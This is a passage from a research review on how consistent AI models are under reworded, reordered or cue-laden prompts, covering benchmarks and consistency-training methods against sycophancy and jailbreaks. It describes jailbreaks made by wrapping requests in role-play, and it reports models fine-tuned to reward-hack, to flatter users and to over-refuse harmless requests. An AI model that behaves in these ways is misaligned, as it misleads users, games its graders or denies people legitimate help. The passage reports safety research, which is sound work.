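In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The researchers made the variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

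The stricter of the two scores below is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
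| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average only 86% on the stricter measure, which penalizes even one mistake heavily. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions in a family correctly in all six runs and the fourth correctly in five. It has answered correctly 96% of the time, but its score for the family is 33%, because only a third of the ways to pick four of the six runs avoid the mistake.

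The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in a panel had failed at least once. The scores are therefore weak evidence about everyday use. Four people tried each original question once. On the questions in the final exam, 90.8% of their answers were correct, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked people for 16 answers in a row, so the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

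The exam tests whether models can still apply a skill after small edits to a question, and often they can't. This isn't quite a test of invariance, because a variant may have a different right answer from the original. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would score 77.4% on the stricter measure, not far below its actual 80.5%. A model that lacked a skill would tend to fail the whole family. However, some edits seem to make a question harder for nearly every model. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Part of the gap therefore reflects the difficulty of particular questions.

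Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions include a picture. The most common mistakes are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors, but a second model found a similar visual share of 72%. Extra reasoning helps little with these mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on question families without pictures.

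In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Solving the old puzzle is what Jacobsen and colleagues call excessive invariance. Making models less sensitive to wording in general could make this error more common.

### Rotated and shrunken pictures

The exam's edits don't follow a single rule, so they can't show which visual invariances are missing. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (April 2026) tested rotation and scale separately on six vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open Qwen models from Alibaba with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All six are older than the leading models in the table above.

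Each model saw two pictures and had to say whether rotating the first would produce the second. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches of objects | Characters from 50 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7% | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6% | 52.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% | 52.3% | 50.7% |
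| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.0% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise familiar objects and do not reason about shape. The models did worse on sketches than on photographs, which supports this. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on printed English letters (74.3%) than on the mostly unfamiliar scripts, so familiarity is probably not the whole explanation.

Nearly all the errors were "no" answers to matching pairs. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the share of rotated Malayalam characters that GPT-5.2 accepted from 34% to 85%, while its rate of correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. So GPT-5.2 could often recognize the match, and much of its failure may have come from how it interpreted the question. The examples helped some of the smaller models only by making them answer "yes" more often, whether or not the pairs matched.

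Judging whether one picture is a rotation of another is also different from being invariant to rotation. When asked what object the pictures showed, every model was right at least 94% of the time, even on sketches. This doesn't establish that the models are invariant, because they saw an upright picture alongside the rotated one and could have named the object from the upright picture alone.

The scale test is more relevant to the heuristic. The researchers shrank a character to between 10% and 90% of its size, told the model to ignore size, and asked whether it was still the same character. All six models scored about 99% or more on printed English letters but only 74% to 83% on the 50 scripts. Some intricate characters may be illegible at a tenth of their size, which would lower the scores of even a perfectly scale-invariant model. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a more basic problem,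 since it recognized only 63% of identical pairs as the same character.

The researchers looked inside this model for the cause. In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language part then processes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder produced fairly similar numbers for a character and its rotated copy, yet the whole model recognised only about 2% of rotated pairs. This suggests that the language part loses information that the encoder keeps. It is only a hint, because an encoder that produced similar numbers for every black character on a white background would also score well, even though those numbers would contain very little information about which character it was. The comparison also covers just one small model.

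*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on a harder task. Each model saw a picture of a short string and had to predict how it would read upside down. For example, 68 becomes 89. The paper tested nine open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. Seven of them read at least 89% of the strings correctly, both in the original picture and in the rotated one. But when the models saw only the original, even the best, MiniCPM-V-4.5, predicted the rotated string just 6.1% of the time, though it could read about 96% of the rotated strings when it saw them.

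In the notation used earlier, these models can compute f(gx) when they see the rotated picture, but they can't apply g to their own answer f(x). A model can read very well without this ability, so the result doesn't show poor invariance. The models also did badly when they received the string as text, so the failure isn't purely visual. Wang and colleagues found a pattern inside Qwen3.5-VL-9B like the one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's internal state came to resemble its state when reading the rotated picture, but the last layers still favoured the original string. Both results cover only small open models, and GPT-5.2's scores on photographs are a good reason not to assume that larger models fail in the same way.

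### Reworded problems

Two studies of rewording differ on whether larger models are more stable. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (March 2026) reported in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* that stability falls as models in the same family get larger. They gave seven open models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions, including the unchanged original, a paraphrase, a version with the facts in a different order and one set in a business context. The models answered in a single reply, so "agentic" in the title describes the intended use more than the test.

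The researchers scored each reply by its similarity to a reference solution, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. They called a reply stable if its score changed by less than 0.05.

| Family | Smaller model | Stable replies | Larger model | Stable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30B | 79.6% | 235B | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 70B | 50.7% | 405B | 67.1% |
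| gpt-oss | 20B | 27.0% | 120B | 64.5% |

Only Qwen3 clearly fits the claim. The larger gpt-oss model was far more stable than the smaller one, while the larger Hermes model had more stable replies but a bigger average change in score. The Qwen3 difference is about 15 replies out of 152, and the paper's list of statistically significant differences includes no pair from the same family.

The measure is also weak, because two solutions can be worded almost identically and end in different numbers. Each model answered each version only once, with some randomness in its choice of words, so a score could change even if the rewording had no effect. Every model's score did fall when the problem came with a contrasting scenario, by between 0.09 and 0.45 on average, but de Zarzà and colleagues note that this version does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning.

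The July study, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is much better designed. It tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and graded the answers for correctness. The researchers removed the randomness from the models' replies and used two automatic checks to discard paraphrases that had changed the meaning. Human reviewers then checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs of original question and paraphrase, and judged that 92% to 98% of them had the same meaning.

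Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, as in earlier studies, but on up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. For example, GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 94.0% on the original wording and 93.6% by majority across wordings, but 15% of the problems received conflicting grades. Accuracy barely changed because right answers gained on some problems nearly offset those lost on others.

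A model can get conflicting grades without ever answering correctly, because the factual benchmarks have three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B got conflicting grades on 47% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, but answered only about 1% of them correctly, so it was mostly switching between a wrong answer and no answer. Some conflicts must also come from the few paraphrases that changed a question's meaning.

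In this study, larger models were more consistent. Among the six Qwen3 models, conflicts on GSM8K fell from 47.6% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 16.5% for the largest (32 billion). This study is better evidence than the March result because it grades correctness on far more questions. But the strongest model Faghih and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1, so their numbers are out of date for today's best models. The direction of the trend probably still holds, since newer and larger models also tend to do better on *Humanity's First Exam*.

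They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model writes its own paraphrases before answering. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers in six of seven models, but usually because the models guessed more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%.

### Removing order or training against it

Invariance to wording is hard to guarantee because nobody can list every paraphrase of a question. Consistency training is one attempt to learn it, by teaching a model to behave alike across related prompts. Order is simpler because a question with four answer options has exactly 24 orderings, which form an orbit on which the right answer never changes. Running the model on all 24 and taking a vote would make it invariant to order, just as averaging over quarter turns makes an image model invariant to those turns, but it would take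 24 times the compute.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, build the invariance into the model. The central operation of a language model, attention, takes a weighted sum over the pieces of text, and a sum doesn't depend on order. Order enters in two other ways. Each piece of text carries a position number, and a mask lets each piece see only the ones before it. Set-LLM changes both:

- Every option starts from the same position number. If the question occupies positions 0 to 5, each option begins at 6. The word order inside an option still counts, but no option comes first.
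- The pieces of one option can't see the pieces of another. Without this rule, the model could not tell "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great" if the two statements were members of a set, because "great" and "awful" would have the same position number.

Swapping two options then only swaps their internal representations. The answer draws on all of them through a sum, so it stays exactly the same. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. "Every order" means the model had to answer correctly in every arrangement of the options the researchers tried (only 24 of the 120 on CommonsenseQA).

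| Test and number of options | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, every order | Ordinary, vote over orders | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, 2 | 86.9% | 81.7% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| SIQA, 3 | 77.5% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 80.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, 4 | 74.2% | 53.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 | 81.3% | 74.9% | 81.6% | 83.3% |

Across four tests and five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model in all 20 comparisons on the "every order" measure and in 18 of 20 when scores were averaged across orders. These results support the narrow form of the heuristic.

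Its drawbacks are mostly practical. The altered model needs retraining, and Egressy and Stühmer retrained it separately for each test. It also has to run at 32-bit precision, which is slower, since rounding errors at lower precision depend on the order of the additions. Someone must mark which parts of a prompt form a set, and the options can't be labeled with letters or numbers, because those would impose an order. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how the change affects the model's other abilities.

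Later work suggests that the retraining is essential. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) applied a similar design to three small vision-language models. This reduced their sensitivity to order, but also their average accuracy. Training each altered model to match the original model's answer probabilities recovered the accuracy, and worked two to four points better than ordinary fine-tuning.

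In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture unchanged and addressed the order of a different list, the worked examples that a user puts in a prompt. They tested Llama-3-8B on two tasks with up to six examples, searching for the worst ordering of the examples in each prompt. The worst ordering cut the score to half its average or less on over 50% of prompts in one task and over 80% in the other. Adding examples generally raised the average score but could make the worst case worse.

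To fix this, they use adversarial training that changes the order of examples instead of pixels. Six examples have 720 orderings, too many to try at every step, so a second, smaller network proposes one that makes the task harder. It estimates how much harder the task would become if each pair of examples were swapped, turns these estimates into probabilities over orderings, and samples from them. The two networks train against each other. The developer discards the smaller one after training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

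Chen and colleagues report better average and worst-case results on tasks outside the training data, with gains of 24% to 40% on prompts that were longer and had more examples than those in training. Both improvements fit Yang and colleagues' argument that worst-case training needn't reduce accuracy when every version of an input has the same right answer. But because the model only learns the invariance, it may still fail on some orderings. Developers also have to train a second network alongside the first.

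Set-LLM and PEARL were tested on different lists, so their gains aren't comparable. For a model that grades other models' answers, where candidate order should never matter, Set-LLM's guarantee seems worth the retraining. PEARL is more practical for a general assistant, because order matters in some of the lists it handles and it can't rely on users to mark the lists where order doesn't matter.

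## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt

The order of the answer options should not affect a model's answer, and often neither should the user's opinion. If someone asks what 2 + 2 is and adds that they like the answer 5, a model should still answer 4, but language models often go along with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Position*, a 2026 paper that shares its short title with the one on certified robustness, Pres, Li and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of f(gx) = f(x), where g adds a stated preference to the prompt x without changing the question. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, so the failure only becomes clear when someone compares the replies with and without the opinion.

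Irrelevant cues can also stop a model from refusing a dangerous request. The model may refuse when the request is worded plainly but comply when the user wraps it in a story or role-play, a trick known as a jailbreak. The wrapping doesn't make the request any less dangerous, so a model that ignored the wrapping would refuse both versions.

Nobody knows how to build a layer that is invariant to opinions or stories, so developers have to train models for that invariance. Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour on the plain prompt as the target, so nobody has to write out the right answers. But a model can be consistent in useless ways, for example by giving the same overcautious reply to everything, so Pres and colleagues suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness.

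### Matching the answer to the clean prompt

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the idea. James Chua and colleagues had introduced the simpler one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), to reduce sycophancy and similar biases. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5", and record its answer.
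2. Make a wrapped prompt by adding a cue, such as a sentence before the question claiming that a maths expert usually picks (B).
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped prompt.

If the recorded answer consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

BCT loss = −(the sum over t of log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y))

Suppose the model answered "A" to the clean prompt, but the cue cuts the probability of "A" to 0.3. The loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The loss doesn't depend on the correct answer, so if the model had answered "B" to the clean prompt, the same training would have made it more likely to answer "B" to the wrapped prompt.

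Irpan and colleagues generate the recorded answers just before training, using the model they are about to train. Developers could instead reuse a stored set of good answers, but these can go stale. The developer's guidelines may have changed since someone wrote the answers, or the answers may come from a weaker model and make the new one worse.

### Matching the internal activations

Irpan and colleagues' own method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's internal state. At every position in the text, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Write h(t, l) for the list at position t after layer l. The loss is

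ACT loss = the average over t and l of ‖h(t, l) on the wrapped prompt − h₀(t, l) on the clean prompt‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before training. The penalty resembles Yang and colleagues' penalty on disagreement between an image and its transformed copy, except that one side is held fixed. Training can therefore only pull the wrapped prompt's activations towards the clean prompt's, rather than moving both towards a midpoint. If the activations at some position were (3, 1) and (1, 2), that position would add 2² + 1² = 5 to the penalty.

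The two prompts have different lengths, so the method compares only the text that both end with. In the arithmetic example, this is the whole question, because the cue comes before it. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at every position, the model's behaviour became unstable. If the cue comes at the end of the prompt, there is very little shared text to compare.

Before training anything, they tested whether matching activations would help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on clean prompts and copied them into the model as it processed the wrapped prompts. Without copying, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Copying at just one layer raised this to 65%, and copying at every layer and prompt position raised it to 86%.

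The 86% is about as high as this score can go. Without any cue, the model gets 61% of the questions right. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it picks each one about 13% of the time, so a model that ignored the suggestion would avoid the suggested wrong answer about 87% of the time. Copying therefore removed nearly all of the cue's effect. ACT is meant to build the same result into the weights, but the trained model scored only 64%, which is about two-fifths of the way from its original score to the maximum. One likely reason is that the training covers only the shared ending, whereas the copying covered the whole prompt.

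### Results on sycophancy and refusals

Irpan and colleagues tested four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In the sycophancy experiments, they trained the models on questions from ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

The two baselines are direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one, and ordinary fine-tuning on stored answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The last column gives a rough ceiling, found by applying the calculation above to each model's accuracy without a cue.

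| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Stored answers | If the cue had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% | 97% |

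BCT and ACT did about equally well, and both beat the baselines on every model except the smallest. They typically closed about half the gap to the ceiling on the three larger Gemma models, but much less on Gemini. With BCT, accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, rising slightly on the Gemma models and falling from 90.3% to 89.1% on Gemini. Training on the stored answers cut Gemini's accuracy to 66.4%, which is good evidence for using fresh ones.

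For refusals, they trained on harmful requests that the model refused when plain but answered when wrapped. They then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from two test sets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and how often it answered harmless requests that merely look harmful, from XSTest and WildJailbreak. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the stored answers now coming from Gemini 2.0 Flash:

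| Training | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildguardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Stored answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT almost eliminated harmful compliance on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The drop in helpfulness was smaller on Gemma 2 27B, where BCT cut compliance on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 3.5% and the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests the model answered fell from 93.3% to 90.5%. The harmless test sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts. Irpan and colleagues say that some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

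The extra refusals suggest that BCT did not make Gemini invariant to the wrapping, since an invariant model would answer a harmless request however it was wrapped. In the training data, the right response to a wrapped prompt was always a refusal, so a model could do just as well by learning to refuse anything with suspicious wrapping. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless lookalikes to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would address the problem. This seems plausible, since training on those examples would penalise the model for refusing them.

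BCT and ACT also seem to change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. Training with ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. Training Gemini with both at once gave about the same results as BCT alone.

### Variants from May and June 2026

BCT trains a model on answers that it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages a model to memorise the surface of the training examples. In their version, published in May, the model writes a new reply to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token of the reply:

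gap = log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

where p₀ is the frozen copy. Training lowers the average gap. If the cue leads the model to say "B" with probability 0.8 and the copy gives "B" a probability of 0.1, the gap is log 8, or about 2.1, and training makes "B" less likely. The model thus gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes.

Averaged across three models, the new method reduced the share of questions on which the model gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%. BCT reduced it to 11.2%. Training gpt-oss-20b against sycophancy with BCT also lowered its scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original.

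Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. In a harder test, which used an attacking model trained separately against each defended model, the new method resisted about 99% of attacks. The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT, 87% in the abstract and about 95% in the results, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The new method needs more computation because the model has to keep writing new replies for the frozen copy to score.

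*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) added two more internal targets to match. One is the attention pattern, or how much weight the model gives to each earlier piece of text. The other is the activations inside the blocks that process each position between attention steps. On new sycophancy prompts, these methods reduced the cue's effect to about 2% and 19% of its original size, and both did substantially better than BCT.

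They also tried consistency training on four other failures. In one, an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. In another, the model starts to sound distressed after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. BCT helped with all four, but the three methods that match internal states made the distress worse. This makes sense because the distress builds up over several replies, while these methods compare only the text that two prompts share.

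Gautam and colleagues tested transfer on Gemma 3 27B and got mixed results. BCT on jailbreaks alone reduced the effect of sycophantic cues to 42% of its original size, but the model complied with 51% of harmful requests on ClearHarm, no better than the original model's 49%. BCT against distress raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone pressing for something dangerous.

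### Consistency training on deliberately flawed models

All these methods assume that the model's own behaviour is worth copying. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it isn't. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four flaws:

- Reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that passes only the known test cases.
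- Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour (here, risky financial advice) makes a model harmful more broadly.
- A spurious correlation, in which the model treats any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review is positive.
- Sycophancy about arithmetic. The model sees about 20 examples in which a user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it, and then goes on to confirm wrong ones.

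This gave them 108 flawed models, to which they applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model writes its own training answers and then trains on them:

- Self-confidence keeps whichever of three answers the model finds most probable.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different procedures, and a separate ranking model chooses one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one in another format.
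- Self-refinement has the model revise its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer and attach the grade.

Africa and Mani report 602 training runs. The table shows how often the flaw became less common and the average change in percentage points for BCT and ACT.

| Flaw | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Average change, BCT | Average change, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
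| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it usually failed to reduce sycophancy and often made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle because it takes many forms, whereas agreeing with the user is a single coherent strategy that comes out the same way every time. As evidence, they found that when an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote training answers for the same prompts, the two models' answers differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. In the 70-billion models, though, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, perhaps because larger models exploit loopholes more coherently, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

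The large drops for BCT and ACT call for some caution. In one of the paper's tables, models trained with these two methods averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, while those trained with the other five averaged about 52%. The paper's capability tables aren't fully consistent, but if this one is right, many of the BCT and ACT models may have stopped hacking rewards because they had lost most of their capabilities. Irpan and colleagues saw no such collapse in their models, so neither method inevitably causes it.

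### When choosing among answers makes a flaw worse

Africa and Mani also proved a result about methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, such as the model's confidence or a grade from another model. If the probability that an answer is bad never falls as its score rises, keeping the top-scoring answer can't lower the share of bad answers and generally raises it. If that probability never rises with the score, keeping the top-scoring answer can't raise the share of bad answers and generally lowers it.

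The proof takes two steps. First, the highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score, because it stays below a level t only if all k scores do:

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)^k

This probability shrinks as k grows. Second, the method uses only the scores, so the chance that the chosen answer is bad is the average of η at the highest score. If answers with higher scores are more likely to be bad, raising the highest score also raises this average. The argument holds only if the k answers are independent draws from the model.

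For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are bad and the method keeps one of three. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the method keeps a good answer only when all three are good, so the share of bad answers becomes

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

If bad answers always score lowest, the method keeps a bad one only when all three are bad, so the share of bad answers falls from 40% to 0.4³, or about 6%. If the score is unrelated to quality, the share stays at 40%. This dependence on the score is worrying for sycophancy because a model that has learned to flatter may be most confident when it is flattering.

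But the paper's evidence suggests that selection isn't the main cause of the changes. When Africa and Mani sorted answers by score, the share of bad ones usually varied by less than ten points from the lowest scores to the highest. In one case, it ranged from 47% to 56%. If the share rose steadily with score over that range, keeping the best of three answers would raise it by only about two points. In a separate test on reward hacking, keeping a single answer without selection worked about as well as choosing among as many as 16, and sometimes better.

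They think the main cause is a shift in the training data. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers exposes it to prompts and a response style that differ from those that produced the flaw, which may be enough to weaken the flaw if it is brittle. To test this, they trained each model on its single most probable answer to each prompt, without any scoring. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, similar to the results with the full methods.

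Sycophancy followed a different pattern, barely changing on average with plain self-training (−0.7 points) but rising by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. Africa and Mani infer that selection or refinement contributes to the rise. But the theorem can't explain most of it, because self-refinement and self-rewarding, which had the two largest increases, don't choose among several answers. Diverse decoding, which does choose among several answers, lowered sycophancy slightly. Only one of the five methods was significantly worse than plain self-training in a direct comparison.

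The rise also depends heavily on the starting model. Across the five self-labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned only to continue text, but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to be a helpful assistant. The average rise over all five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters was 4.2 points, so by these figures the base Llama model accounts for nearly all of the average rise. Because people mostly use instruction-tuned models, the finding is less worrying for them than for developers who apply consistency training to a base model before instruction tuning.

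### Good clean answers and irrelevant cues

The two papers reached seemingly contradictory results, but with different starting models. Irpan and colleagues used normal assistants, which usually behave well when the prompt contains no cue, so training them to behave the same way when a cue is present spreads good behaviour. They also trained only on harmful requests that the model already refused in plain form, and they acknowledge that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, and they point out that such a model's own answers often contain the flaw that training is meant to remove.

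This explanation works well for the five methods in which a model writes its own training answers, but less well for BCT and ACT. A clean prompt in the arithmetic test asks only for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so it contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Sycophancy may have risen anyway partly because of the apparent loss of general ability, since a model that can't work out the right answer can't correct the user.

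Consistency training also assumes that the cue is irrelevant, and a user's suggestion often isn't. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is A and a 40% chance that it is B, and a user who is right 80% of the time says B. The probability of B is now

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

A model that is perfectly invariant to the suggestion would still answer A and would usually be wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same excessive invariance in image classifiers.

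In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin looked for this problem by training instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, the attention-matching method and rate matching. Rate matching, which Sohaib Imran and colleagues proposed in June, uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for picking the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it. Earlier tests of these methods had used only cues that suggested a wrong answer, so they couldn't show whether a model had also stopped following correct suggestions.

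On questions that the models got wrong without help, the original models followed both correct and wrong suggestions more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less. The influence of correct suggestions fell by about as much as that of wrong ones, with a difference of between −2 and +7 percentage points depending on the method. We would expect this because all the losses are lowest when the model ignores the cue.

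Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing BCT's target answers. In one version, they shifted the targets towards the suggested option, as if the user were right with a certain probability. In another, they used the known correct answers to correct or discard bad targets. Neither version taught the models to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models kept more of the benefit from correct suggestions but resisted wrong ones less.

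The learned invariance also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question. When test cues were also there, every method removed at least 80% of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than 10% of that tendency, and BCT slightly increased it in Llama. Rate matching on Llama was the least affected by position. Putting the training cues in several places made BCT work for cues at the end too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

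These experiments cover two fairly small models that answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning, so larger models might learn to be more selective. Gupta and colleagues also point to an approach that seems to avoid the problem. It uses reinforcement learning with cues that are right half the time and rewards the model for correct answers rather than consistent ones. Models trained this way still did well when the cue was right. However, the developer has to know the correct answers, and much of the appeal of consistency training is that it works without them.

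## Whether robust features are easier for people to understand

Gupta and colleagues could find out what their models had learned to ignore only by testing them on new cues. A developer who could see which features a model relies on might notice such problems sooner, and several researchers have argued that these features are easier to see in robust models. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT concluded this in 2019 from experiments on image classifiers. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, later argued that training a network to resist attacks tends to make explanations of its outputs clearer, and that training it to have clearer explanations tends to make it harder to attack.

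Casper considers two explanations for this pattern. One is that both qualities are side effects of regularisation, meaning any pressure during training that keeps a network simple. The other is that the features a tiny perturbation can reverse are also the ones people can't understand, so discouraging them improves both qualities. Casper thinks the pattern alone doesn't favour either explanation, but leans towards the second because of other evidence, mainly an experiment by Mądry's group.

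"Easier to understand" can mean several things. A robust model might have clearer gradients, features that match human concepts, or more faithful explanations, meaning ones that more accurately describe what the model does. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

### Useful features that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the two classes have labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful when

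average of y·f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation of every input:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but stops helping when an attacker perturbs the input. For example, "furriness" might have an average of 0.5, which an attacker can lower by only 0.1, to 0.4. A faint pattern of pixels might have an average of 0.8, which an attacker can lower by 2, to −1.2, so it indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training favours the pattern because it predicts the label better when there is no attack.

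To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
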